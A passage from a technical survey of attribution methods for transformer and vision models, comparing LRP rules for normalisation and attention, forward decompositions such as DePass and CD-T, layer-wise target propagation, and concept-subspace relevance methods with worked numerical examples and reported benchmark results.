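With more than two factors, the scores depend on how the program groups the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the program computes 2 · 3 first, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 · 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Removing any one factor reduces the output from 24 to zero, so single-input removal gives each factor a score of 24 under either grouping.

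They also built two small attention networks for handwritten digits that had the same weights and outputs but multiplied in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at 0.79, while integrated gradients gave both identical scores. These networks had no softmax, the function that turns attention scores into attention weights. In a standard head, the softmax between the two products prevents regrouping them, and the experiment does not measure how much grouping matters there.

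### Normalisation

Transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. The output's derivative in the direction of the input is therefore almost zero, so the gradient-times-input scores sum to almost zero.

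For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives a first output of 0.6. For that output, gradient times input assigns scores of 0.384 to the first entry and −0.384 to the second, which sum to zero. If the analyst freezes the divisor at 5, the first output becomes x₁/5 and the scores are 0.6 and 0.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient times input passes only ε / (ε + variance) of the relevance through LayerNorm, which is about a millionth when the variance is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶. The paper proposes treating the divisor as a constant, which it calls the LN rule. This conserves relevance but leaves out any influence an input has through the divisor. In the example, removing the second entry would raise the first output from 0.6 to 1, but the rule gives that entry a score of 0.

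Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, but their derivation adds little support for it. The slope at zero is so steep that the first-order term is about a thousand times the true output for the values above. They recover the rule only because they assign the approximation error to the same single input.

### Each rule as a modified gradient

None of these rules needs its own backward pass. Ali and colleagues rewrite the forward computation so that its value stays the same but chosen quantities count as constants, which in the software library PyTorch takes a call to `detach()`. Ordinary gradient times input on the rewritten network then gives the LRP scores. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list the rules in this form, with square brackets around whatever the analyst freezes:

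| Layer | Rewritten computation | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | (x − mean) / [√(variance + ε)] | Divisor receives none |
| Activation function (GELU, SiLU) | x · [multiplier] | Passes through unchanged |
| Attention | Σᵢ [Aᵢ] · vᵢ | All goes to the values |
| Gate | ½ · x · g + ½ · [x · g] | Each branch receives half |

GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of the ReLU that multiply the input by a factor between 0 and 1. At x = 1, GELU outputs 0.84 but has a slope of 1.08, so gradient times input exceeds the output. Holding the factor constant at 0.84 makes the two equal. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early LRP implementations for transformers did not redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks, so older results labelled "LRP" may lack this step.

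Ali and colleagues measured what each of their two rules contributes. Starting from an input of blank tokens, they restored the real ones in order of score and recorded the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, plain gradient times input scored 0.847, freezing the attention weights 0.855, freezing the LayerNorm divisor 0.907, and freezing both 0.908. The LayerNorm rule alone beat the attention rule alone on all nine datasets. The attention rule helped more in a second test, which removed the lowest-scoring tokens first and measured how far the output moved. Adding it to the LayerNorm rule reduced the error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56.

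### Two ways through the softmax

At each position, an attention head takes the inner product of a query vector with the key vector of each position it can read. The softmax turns these match scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. A token can therefore affect the output through its value vector or by changing the weights.

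Ali and colleagues prove that the second route breaks conservation whenever the match scores and the token vectors vary together, which they nearly always do because the scores are computed from the vectors. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it should equal. When they applied both of their rules, the sums followed the output closely. They attribute the remaining gaps to biases.

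Their solution for attention, the AH rule, freezes the weights and sends all relevance through the values. Later papers call the whole method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. AttnLRP instead gives half the relevance to the values and half to the weights, then takes the weights' half back through the softmax with a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

Rᵢ = zᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − Aᵢ · Σₖ Rₖ′)

Here zᵢ is a match score, Aᵢ is the resulting weight and Rᵢ′ is the relevance of that weight. A further halving splits Rᵢ between the query and the key.

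Suppose a head reads two tokens with match scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

| Rule | Value 1 | Value 2 | Match score 1 | Match score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AH | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.09 |

The negative score is informative because raising the first match score would shift weight towards the smaller value and lower the output. But AttnLRP passes on only 2.09 of the 5, and the other 2.91 goes to the constant term of the expansion. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is justified because a softmax over N tokens still outputs 1/N when every match score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They count the constant as an extra neuron and regard its relevance as preserved.

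AttnLRP's total relevance for the two match scores is more reliable than its split between them. Adding 1 to both match scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but their relevance scores become −0.79 and 0.38, which still sum to −0.41.

### Which treatment to use

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two treatments while extending LRP to image transformers that merge or partition image patches between layers. The Taylor expansion retained 0.29 of the relevance and the AH rule 0.82. The 0.29 figure counts the constant term's share as lost, so much of the shortfall comes from AttnLRP's design rather than a fault in it. On ViT-B, a standard image transformer, the Taylor version localised objects better, although its conservation error was more than twice as large. *HiLRP* uses the AH rule by default.

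In the wider benchmark, neither version localised better on every model. On ViT-B, AttnLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 78 percent of images, compared with 70 percent for HiLRP. On DeiT-B, HiLRP scored higher, at 90 percent to AttnLRP's 84 percent.

The evidence on language models is also divided. Achtibat and colleagues used the same kind of removal test as the single-cell study in the previous section, in which a higher score is better. On Llama 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93 on Wikipedia text and 2.50 on movie reviews, while CP-LRP scored 7.85 and 1.72. The scores were much closer on ViT-B when both methods used the gamma rule, at 6.19 for AttnLRP and 6.06 for CP-LRP. For image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax when speed matters.

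You et al. instead compared the scores with the effect of removing each token individually, using the language model BERT. On movie-review sentences, CP-LRP correlated with removal at 0.52 and AttnLRP at 0.22. On full-length reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Applying the AH rule to one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. Their explanation is that when several match scores are large but similar, the local slope of the softmax poorly predicts the effect of removing a token. Neither rule was better on all the single-cell models either. An analyst should therefore test both on the model in question and choose between them using separate data.

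The AH rule assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did, and this rules out some applications. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, adjust a model's keys and values at every generated token so that more AttnLRP relevance falls on the image or audio. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on yes/no questions about objects in pictures from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. Under the AH rule, which detaches the attention weights, the relevance objective would have no gradient with respect to the keys.

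AttnLRP scores cannot be read as shares of the logit. This matters for a claim such as "this sentence accounts for 40 percent of the answer", but less for a ranking. For instance, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) finds which variables a forecasting model depends on by averaging the absolute relevance of each input over many samples, and taking absolute values discards conservation anyway.

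A third option is to avoid a separate rule for the softmax. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients to a whole attention or MLP block, so that the scores add up at the block's boundary. The scores explain the distance between the block's output vector and a reference, not the logit, and they depend on the reference value. On BERT, using the receiving token's own embedding as the reference for attention gave the best results, but this makes that token's own score zero by construction, so it has to be estimated separately.

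### Checks after implementation

The first check is that the rewritten network produces the same output as the original. Nishankar and colleagues report that no logit changed by more than 10⁻⁶ in two of their models.

The next quantity to check is the sum of relevance at each layer, divided by the number being explained. The simplest place to measure it is the residual stream between blocks, summed over all positions, because every path passes through it. If the ratio drops to zero, a normalisation layer has usually kept its ordinary gradient. If it grows with each layer going backward, relevance was probably not halved at a product. A slow decline is normal where biases or ε absorb relevance. For AttnLRP, the sum should include the softmax constant. At the input, the sum must also include the relevance of position information. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing rules for transformers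 ignore positional encodings and so violate conservation.

A good-looking heat map does not replace this check. Nishankar and colleagues compared AttnLRP with HiLRP on five image transformers, without adding rules to AttnLRP for the models' unusual layers. They counted a hit when the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object.

| Model | AttnLRP sum | AttnLRP hits | HiLRP sum | HiLRP hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
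| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

Even where the relevance summed to zero, the map still peaked on the object in at least 80 percent of images. HiLRP's sums are far from 1. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only between tokens, and attribute the loss at the pixels to the gamma rule in the first layers. They give the range as one sixth to four fifths of the logit, which leaves out their lowest result, 0.13. A paper that reports conservation should state the layer where it was measured.

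A zero sum can have an easily missed cause in the software. A popular library of image models defines variants of its normalisation layers that bypass changes to the parent class, so the frozen divisor never takes effect. HiLRP includes an audit that stops the run if any such layer executes unmodified. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces the risk by attaching rules to the basic operations that the software records during the forward pass, instead of to named modules. If such a method splits relevance equally between the two factors of every product, its scores will still depend on how the factors are grouped.

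Correct sums don't guarantee that the relevance went to the right inputs, so the implementation should also reproduce a layer worked out by hand. The two-token head above is enough for this test. Its values should receive 3 and 2 under the AH rule, or 1.5 and 1 under AttnLRP, with −0.41 for the first match score. LXT, the AttnLRP software library, includes a slower version that writes the rules out explicitly and can be used as a second comparison. These tests should run in double precision, because the 16-bit format Achtibat and colleagues used in their experiments keeps only two or three significant digits.

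The last check is for denominators near zero. Several earlier methods made the softmax conserve relevance, either by passing the relevance straight through or by sharing the constant term equally among the match scores. Both approaches can assign relevance to a match score of exactly zero. The error doesn't show at that layer, but the next rule down divides by the zero. On Llama 2-7B, Achtibat and colleagues found relevance values as large as 10¹⁵ with these methods, while values for AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. Dropping the constant term can reverse the signs of the relevance scores, because the remaining terms may sum to a number with the opposite sign to the output. One can test for both problems by giving a head a query and a key at right angles, so that their match score is zero, and inspecting the relevance one layer further down.

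## Splitting a hidden state by the tokens and units it came from

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from one output score and divides it on the way down. Forward decomposition starts at the bottom. The analyst labels the first vectors by source, for instance one label per input token, then works upward and keeps every hidden vector written as a sum of parts:

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ←ₖ

Here xᵢ is the hidden vector at position i and xᵢ←ₖ is the part that came from source k. At the last layer, the analyst scores each source by taking the inner product of its part with the direction of the chosen output. Because the parts are vectors, the analyst can also inspect them at any layer without first choosing an output.

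Linear layers require no decisions, because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the products. The analyst has to choose a rule for dividing the result among the parts wherever the network adds a bias, multiplies two quantities that both have parts, or applies a nonlinear function.

### One phrase and everything else

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition for the LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and controls its memory with multiplying factors called gates. The method splits the hidden state h into only two parts, h = β + γ, where β comes from a chosen phrase alone and γ holds everything that involves any other word.

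Suppose the network multiplies 2 + 1 by 3 + 1, where the 2 and the 3 come from the phrase and the 1s come from the other words. The product is 12, of which 6 comes from the phrase alone, 1 from the other words alone and 5 from mixed terms. Contextual decomposition puts the mixed terms in γ, so the phrase scores 6. If the analyst scores the other words instead, they get 1. Each run accounts for the full 12, but the two scores add up to only 7 because the mixed terms go into γ both times.

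Murdoch and colleagues handle the nonlinear functions inside the gates by averaging each term's effect over the orders in which the terms could be added. This average is a Shapley value, and it takes little compute because there are at most four terms.

They tested contextual decomposition on sentiment classifiers. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", it gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while the older methods they tried scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. They also compared each method's word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression. On movie-review sentences, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the others. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and between 0.34 and 0.56 for the other methods. These correlations measure agreement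 with a simpler model and don't show how the LSTM's output changes when a word changes.

### Contextual decomposition for transformers

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to transformers under the name CD-T. CD-T divides a linear layer's bias between β and γ in proportion to the absolute size of each part's own term. In attention, it splits the queries, keys and values into β and γ parts. It computes match scores from the β queries and β keys, applies a softmax to get β attention weights, and multiplies the β values by those weights. The result is the β part of the head's output, and the rest goes to γ.

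The two-token head from the previous section shows how this differs from freezing the attention weights. Its weights are 0.75 and 0.25, its values are 4 and 8, and its output is 5. If the first token is the source, the query comes from a later token, and biases are ignored, then the β query is zero. Every β match score is therefore zero, and the softmax gives each token a weight of 0.5. The first token's part is 0.5 · 4 = 2, whereas frozen weights would give 0.75 · 4 = 3. CD-T counts the difference of 1 as an interaction because it arises only from the query giving that token more weight than the other.

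Hsu and colleagues use CD-T to find circuits, which here means sets of attention heads that suffice for a task. They define the β part of a head's output as its deviation from a reference value, the head's average output over a set of altered prompts. They then carry β forward to a target and measure its size there relative to γ. The search starts with the model's output as the target, keeps the most relevant heads, makes them the next targets and repeats. Finally, they drop any head whose removal improves the task score.

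Researchers ran the CD-T search on three tasks in small models and compared the results with circuits previously found by hand. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The ROC AUC averaged 97 percent across the tasks, so a head from the manual circuit almost always ranked above one from outside it. CD-T took seconds, while an established search that patches connections one at a time often took hours.

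However, CD-T's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour less well than the manual circuits did at equal size. On a task that asks for the next variable name in a Python docstring, the CD-T circuit was right on only 57 percent of the prompts that the full model got right. The abstract describes the circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, but the figure means that they beat at least 80 percent of random circuits, including much larger ones. The relevance measure ignores sign, which helped the search find heads that work against the correct answer, but the analyst has to determine separately which heads those are.

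### From attention weights to vector parts

A separate line of work began with attention weights, which show how much a head attends to each token but not how large that token's value vector is. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) traces the history of this work. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced each weight with the length of the weighted value vector, and a year later they added the residual connection, which they found crucial to the flow of information. GlobEnc and ALTI later covered several layers by combining the tables of token-to-token scores from each layer, a procedure called rollout.

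Rollout loses information because each table entry is a single number. If a token adds (3, 0) to a hidden vector and the next layer uses only the second coordinate, the token has no effect on that layer, but rollout still counts it as contributing a vector of length 3.

DecompX therefore carries the vectors themselves through the network. It freezes the attention weights, the divisor in LayerNorm, and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input, as the LRP rules of the previous section do. It splits each bias among the parts according to the absolute inner product of the bias with each part. It also carries the parts through the classifier at the top, so every token gets a positive or negative score for each class.

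With those quantities frozen, the network is linear in its token vectors, so propagating the parts forward to the output gives the same scores as propagating the output direction back to the tokens. Apart from the biases, DecompX should therefore agree with LRP when LRP uses the AH rule for attention and the matching rules for normalisation and activation functions.

Some recent work has returned to tables of single numbers to follow long chains. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up all paths from an image through the reasoning that a vision-language model writes before its answer. In one example, this raised the patch showing an officer's cap from 164th to 2nd among 176 image patches. The table keeps only positive numbers, so it loses direction, like rollout.

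### DePass step by step

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply forward decomposition to current language models. The sources can be tokens, attention heads, neurons or subspaces of the residual stream. For tokens, the procedure is:

1. At the embedding layer, assign each position's whole vector to its own token and zero to every other token.
2. At each normalisation, divide every part by the divisor observed in the ordinary forward pass.
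3. At each attention head, pass every part through the value and output matrices and mix positions with the observed attention weights.
4. At each MLP neuron, take the inner product of every part with the neuron's input weights, apply a softmax across the parts, and divide the neuron's observed output in those proportions.
5. After the last layer, take the inner product of every part with the direction of the chosen next token.

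Step 4 differs from the earlier methods. If a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one source and −1 from another, its output is 2. The softmax weights are e³ / (e³ + e⁻¹) = 0.982 and 0.018, which divide the output into shares of about 1.96 and 0.04.

| Sharing rule | Source sending 3 | Source sending −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (DePass) | 1.96 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Average over orders (contextual decomposition) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
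| Proportional (DecompX, LRP's 0 rule) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Removing the second source would raise the neuron's output from 2 to 3, so negative scores describe that source's effect better. The softmax cannot produce them because it gives every source a share with the same sign as the neuron's output.

The softmax also gives a share to sources that contributed nothing to the neuron, because e⁰ is 1. Adding 100 such sources to the example reduces the first source's share from 1.96 to 0.33, while the added sources get 1.66 in total. Under proportional sharing, they would get zero. This dilution probably matters more in long prompts, where each token is a separate source.

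The scores also depend on how finely the analyst splits the input. When Hong and colleagues treated the two tokens of "Catalonia" as separate sources, the tokens scored 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. As a single source, the word scored 6.38. The pieces of the surname "Darrieux" scored a total of 6.05 as separate sources and 4.12 as one. Proportional sharing with the same frozen quantities would give the same total either way.

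Despite this, the softmax did better in Hong and colleagues' own test, which used Llama-2-7B-chat and factual prompts from a dataset called Known 1000. Masking the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores reduced the probability of the correct answer by 80.8 percent with the softmax, 59.4 percent with a linear split, and 64.8 percent with a linear split after shifting the inputs to be non-negative. The softmax probably did better because proportional sharing, like the 0 rule, is unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel, while a softmax share can't exceed the neuron's output.

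### What "exact" means here

Hong and colleagues say that DePass recovers each part's exact contribution. The contributions do add up exactly to the total, but they would with any weights that add up to 1, including equal weights, which would give 1 and 1 in the example. Contextual decomposition has the same limitation. Murdoch and colleagues call it exact, but *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) says it only approximates a word's impact, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions adds further error.

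Hsu and colleagues claim that CD-T's equations involve "no approximations". To keep the calculation stable, however, their program changes entries where β and γ have opposite signs, setting one to zero and the other to their sum. If β is 5 and γ is −3, they become 2 and 0, which preserves the total but changes the attribution.

So the decomposition is exact in the sense that its parts add up to the whole, but removing a source would not necessarily change the output by that source's score. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from comparing their token scores with two versions of LRP and with information flow routes, a method that traces tokens through a graph of the model. They decline to rank the four methods because each has its own propagation rule and there is no ground truth.

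Like the AH rule, DePass gives a source no credit for changing where a head attends. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and note that decomposing a match score would require a term for every pair of parts. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) separates position from content in attention patterns, but only for the first layer of GPT-2 small.

### Tracing a truthfulness direction to the prompt

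Hong and colleagues used DePass to find which words in a prompt made a model's hidden states look untruthful. They trained a linear classifier to separate hidden states from truthful and untruthful prompts. The classifier's weight vector w is a direction in activation space, and its inner product with a hidden state, w · xᵢ, divides into one term per prompt token.

They then gave models a question together with a false statement. An earlier method, TACS, removes each token whose hidden state looks untruthful. But a harmless word may look untruthful only because attention has copied information into it from a false word. Hong and colleagues instead traced the untruthful-looking hidden states back to the prompt tokens that contributed most to them, and removed the same number of tokens as TACS. The models had to complete factual statements from CounterFact or choose between two answers from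 TruthfulQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in four of the twelve comparisons.

| Model and dataset | Question only | With false statement | TACS mask | DePass mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 83.60 | 70.26 | 71.48 | 76.62 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |

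DePass did better in ten of the twelve cases. Both exceptions were Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, so the claim of consistent improvement is slightly too strong. For Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact, masking undid nearly all the harm. The comparison supports tracing a direction back to its sources over reading it off each token. The evidence would be stronger with a random mask of the same size as a control, because deleting almost any important word from a short false statement might help.

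### Sending the output direction backward

Forward decomposition takes a lot of memory and compute when there are many sources. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 entries, splitting every vector by source token produces about four billion numbers at each layer. In an MLP layer with 14,000 neurons, each neuron is a possible source, so DePass has to process them in batches.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, avoid this cost by reversing the calculation. If A is the linear map from a hidden vector x to the output and t is the direction of the chosen token, then

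⟨Ax, t⟩ = ⟨x, Aᵀt⟩

Layer-wise target propagation (LTP) carries the single vector t down through Aᵀ instead of carrying every part x up through A. It runs the model once, stores the activations, freezes the quantities that make the network nonlinear, and computes an "effective target" at every point of the residual stream. The score of any token, head or neuron is the inner product of its vector with the effective target at that point. Jantsch and colleagues describe LTP as inverting the layers, but their derivation takes gradients, which multiply by the transpose.

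LTP requires one forward and one backward pass, however many units the analyst scores. Each additional unit requires only an inner product, which takes negligible compute compared with a pass through the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, LTP took 4.98 seconds for Known 1000, while DePass took 14.91. For SQuAD v2.0, a set of questions about longer passages, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452.

DePass can't be reversed this way, because its softmax shares depend on how the analyst split the hidden state. Forward decomposition also yields the parts of every hidden state in one pass, whereas a backward pass explains only one direction at one position. This makes the forward method useful for work that covers many positions and layers, such as the truthfulness study.

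LTP takes its backward rules from LRP. It freezes the normalisation divisor and assigns a weight to each branch of a gate or attention head. With the default weights, it divides credit the same way as AttnLRP, including the Taylor rule for the softmax, so it should give almost the same input scores. Jantsch and colleagues don't include AttnLRP among their baselines, so their results don't show whether LTP improves on it.

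LTP also inherits the missing constant term. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between its summed scores and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. A gap of zero would mean full conservation.

Unlike AttnLRP, LTP lets the analyst change the weights. When Jantsch and colleagues ranked units on the IOI task, raising the gate branch's share from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the faithfulness score from 87.74 to 153.37. (Scores can exceed 100 because leaving out units that oppose the answer raises its probability.) At the default weights, LTP did better than ranking heads by activation size on Known 1000 (123.50 vs. 92.77) but worse on IOI (86.87 vs. 92.92).

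They also compared LTP's scores for all 1,024 heads with activation patching on IOI. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 heads were in the top 20 of both methods. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect.

### Two evaluations that disagree

Hong and colleagues tested token scores on Known 1000 and IOI, mainly with Llama-2-13B-chat. Removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the answer more than removing those chosen by gradient or attention methods. When they kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally well, though the attention methods did slightly better.

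Jantsch and colleagues found DePass much weaker. Their total score is the area under the probability curve as the top tokens are restored, minus the area as the top tokens are removed. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include IMDb, a set of film reviews:

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Average raw attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
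| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

On SQuAD, averaging the attention weights did almost as well as LTP, probably because the answer is in one short span that the model attends to directly. On IMDb, DePass did worse than a random order.

Both groups tested Llama-2-7B-chat on Known 1000, so the choice of model and dataset does not explain the whole disagreement. Hong and colleagues found that removing DePass's top tokens caused the sharper drop. Jantsch and colleagues found the reverse, with an area of 7.55 for DePass and 5.97 for average attention, where lower is better.

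The two groups removed tokens differently. Hong and colleagues deleted the masked tokens and joined the rest into a new prompt, which changes the positions of the remaining words. Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings with zeros, which keeps the positions but gives the model vectors that did not occur in its training. Hong and colleagues also scored the absolute change in probability, so a removal that made the answer more likely improved a method's score.

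The marker at the start of the prompt may matter too. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, average attention is 0.30 for this marker and 0.14 for each of the other tokens. If their test allowed the marker to be removed, the first removal would have been wasted on it under the attention methods. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens on Known 1000, which avoids this problem.

None of this explains the result on IMDb, on which Hong and colleagues report no test. Jantsch and colleagues masked only the review and left the instructions intact, so broken instructions can't be the cause. Freezing attention isn't enough to explain it either. LTP still scored 27.44 on IMDb when they set its weights so that all credit went through the values and the ungated branch, which also freezes attention.

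The remaining possible cause is the softmax in step 4, which gives credit to tokens that contribute nothing and hides evidence against the answer. A review has far more tokens than a factual prompt, so this would fit both DePass's failure on IMDb and the softmax's success on Known 1000. It doesn't fit every result, since DePass also scored below a random order on Known 1000 with Qwen2.5-32B (8.24 against 9.79).

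DePass beat LTP on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B, 20.50 to 15.83, and average attention beat it on IMDb with Llama-2-7B, 31.85 to 26.32. Jantsch and colleagues nevertheless say that the other models reproduce the same ordering. They ran each experiment once, and they report two IMDb scores for LTP's default setting on Llama-3.1-8B, 30.17 and 38.26, without explaining the difference. This gap is too small to affect the comparison with DePass on IMDb, but it is much larger than LTP's lead over average attention on SQuAD.

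One could separate the effect of the sharing rule from that of the masking by running DePass on the IMDb reviews with proportional sharing instead of the softmax, once with deleted tokens and once with zeroed embeddings.

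## Finding the directions in a layer that a prediction uses

A network may represent something it has recognised, such as a texture, as a direction across many neurons. In that case, the score of any single unit describes it poorly. An analyst can instead search a layer for the directions most relevant to a chosen output. Unlike tokens, heads and neurons, these directions have to be found during the analysis.

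### Several reasons in one heat map

A heat map gives each pixel a single number, which can combine several effects, as the second input's score of −1 did in the small network. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that heat maps for bird species almost always marked the head or upper body, whatever the species. Such a map doesn't show whether the network relied on the eye's colour or shape, or on a stripe beside it.

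Achtibat and colleagues' method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), filters the backward pass of LRP. The analyst chooses one or more channels in a layer (a channel is the output of one filter across the whole image), sets the relevance of the other channels to zero, and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, one channel's map highlighted a red spot on the head, and the maps of two others highlighted the dotted feathers on the torso. To work out what a channel represents, the researchers look at the images in which it receives the most relevance rather than those in which it is most active, because a channel can be strongly active without mattering to the output.

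CRP works best if each channel stands for one concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes NetDissect, a method that measures how well channels match concepts that people have named. It uses Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The analyst marks the regions where a channel's activation is in its top 0.5 percent. The area where these regions overlap a concept's labelled pixels is then divided by the total area that the two cover. The concept with the highest ratio becomes the channel's label if that ratio exceeds 0.04. When Chormai and colleagues ran NetDissect on a middle layer of VGG16, the best matches covered 114 different concepts, but only 51 of them passed the threshold.

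Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) also uses labels but does not tie a concept to a channel. The analyst trains a linear classifier to detect each concept in the network's second-to-last layer and takes the classifier's weight vector uₖ as the concept's direction. A greedy search then writes the weight vector w of an output class as a sum of concept directions and a remainder r:

w = Σₖ αₖuₖ + r

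Taking the inner product of both sides with the activations splits the class's logit, apart from its bias, into one term per concept and a remainder. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that concept activation vectors, a better-known method, get their directions in the same way. That method works at any layer, but it measures a concept's importance to a prediction instead of dividing up the logit.

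NetDissect and IBD can find only labelled concepts, so other researchers cluster the activations or factorise them into non-negative parts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) represents each concept as a subspace and treats whatever lies outside all of them as one more component, so the components together account for all of the logit except the bias. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) starts from the neurons' axes and learns new ones that are easier to interpret. However, a pattern can dominate the activations even if the output hardly depends on it, so Chormai and colleagues include the output in the search.

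### A rotation and its inverse

Let a be a layer's activation vector, with D entries, and let U be an orthogonal D × D matrix, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying a by Uᵀ rotates it (or reflects it), and multiplying the result by U restores it. If the analyst divides the columns of U into K blocks, U₁ to U_K, then

a = Σₖ Uₖhₖ, where hₖ = Uₖᵀa

Each hₖ holds the coordinates of a in one subspace. Chormai and colleagues insert the two multiplications into the network as a "virtual layer". The output stays the same, but the backward pass runs through K groups of artificial neurons, and the analyst can restrict it to one group at a time. CRP is the special case in which U is the identity matrix and the groups consist of existing channels. In a convolutional layer, a is the vector of all channels at one position in the image, and the same U applies at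 every position.

The relevance of a subspace follows from the 0 rule. Suppose LRP has already given each neuron j in the layer a relevance Rⱼ. The neuron's activation aⱼ is the sum of the contributions (Uₖhₖ)ⱼ from the subspaces, so the rule gives subspace k

Rₖ = Σⱼ [(Uₖhₖ)ⱼ / aⱼ] · Rⱼ

Now write cⱼ for Rⱼ / aⱼ, or zero if the neuron is inactive. Chormai and colleagues call c the context vector, and it describes how the output responds to the activations. Substituting it gives

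Rₖ = (Uₖhₖ)ᵀc = (Uₖᵀa)ᵀ(Uₖᵀc)

To calculate a subspace's relevance, the analyst projects the activations and the context vector onto it and takes the inner product of the projections. The relevances of all the subspaces add up to aᵀc, the layer's total relevance, so conservation holds for any orthogonal U and can't help the analyst choose one.

The same formula holds for gradient times input, where c is the gradient, and for integrated gradients with a zero reference value, where c is the average gradient along the path. With the plain gradient, Rₖ is the subspace's part of a first-order Taylor term, measured from zero activations. Shapley values do not have this form, so Chormai and colleagues first compute them for whole channels and then apply the LRP rule. In a language model, c could be the "effective target" of layer-wise target propagation. Taking c from a modified gradient also avoids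 dividing by activations close to zero.

The last step distributes each Rₖ over the pixels to give K heat maps. With LRP or gradient times input, these maps add up to the ordinary heat map at every pixel. The practical versions for integrated gradients and Shapley values hold c constant during this step. They preserve the overall total if the layers involved output zero for a zero input, but they don't preserve the total at each pixel.

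### Principal relevant component analysis

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance over a set of inputs, usually images of one class. For a single direction u of length 1, the relevance on one input is (uᵀa)(uᵀc), and its average is

½ uᵀΣu, where Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

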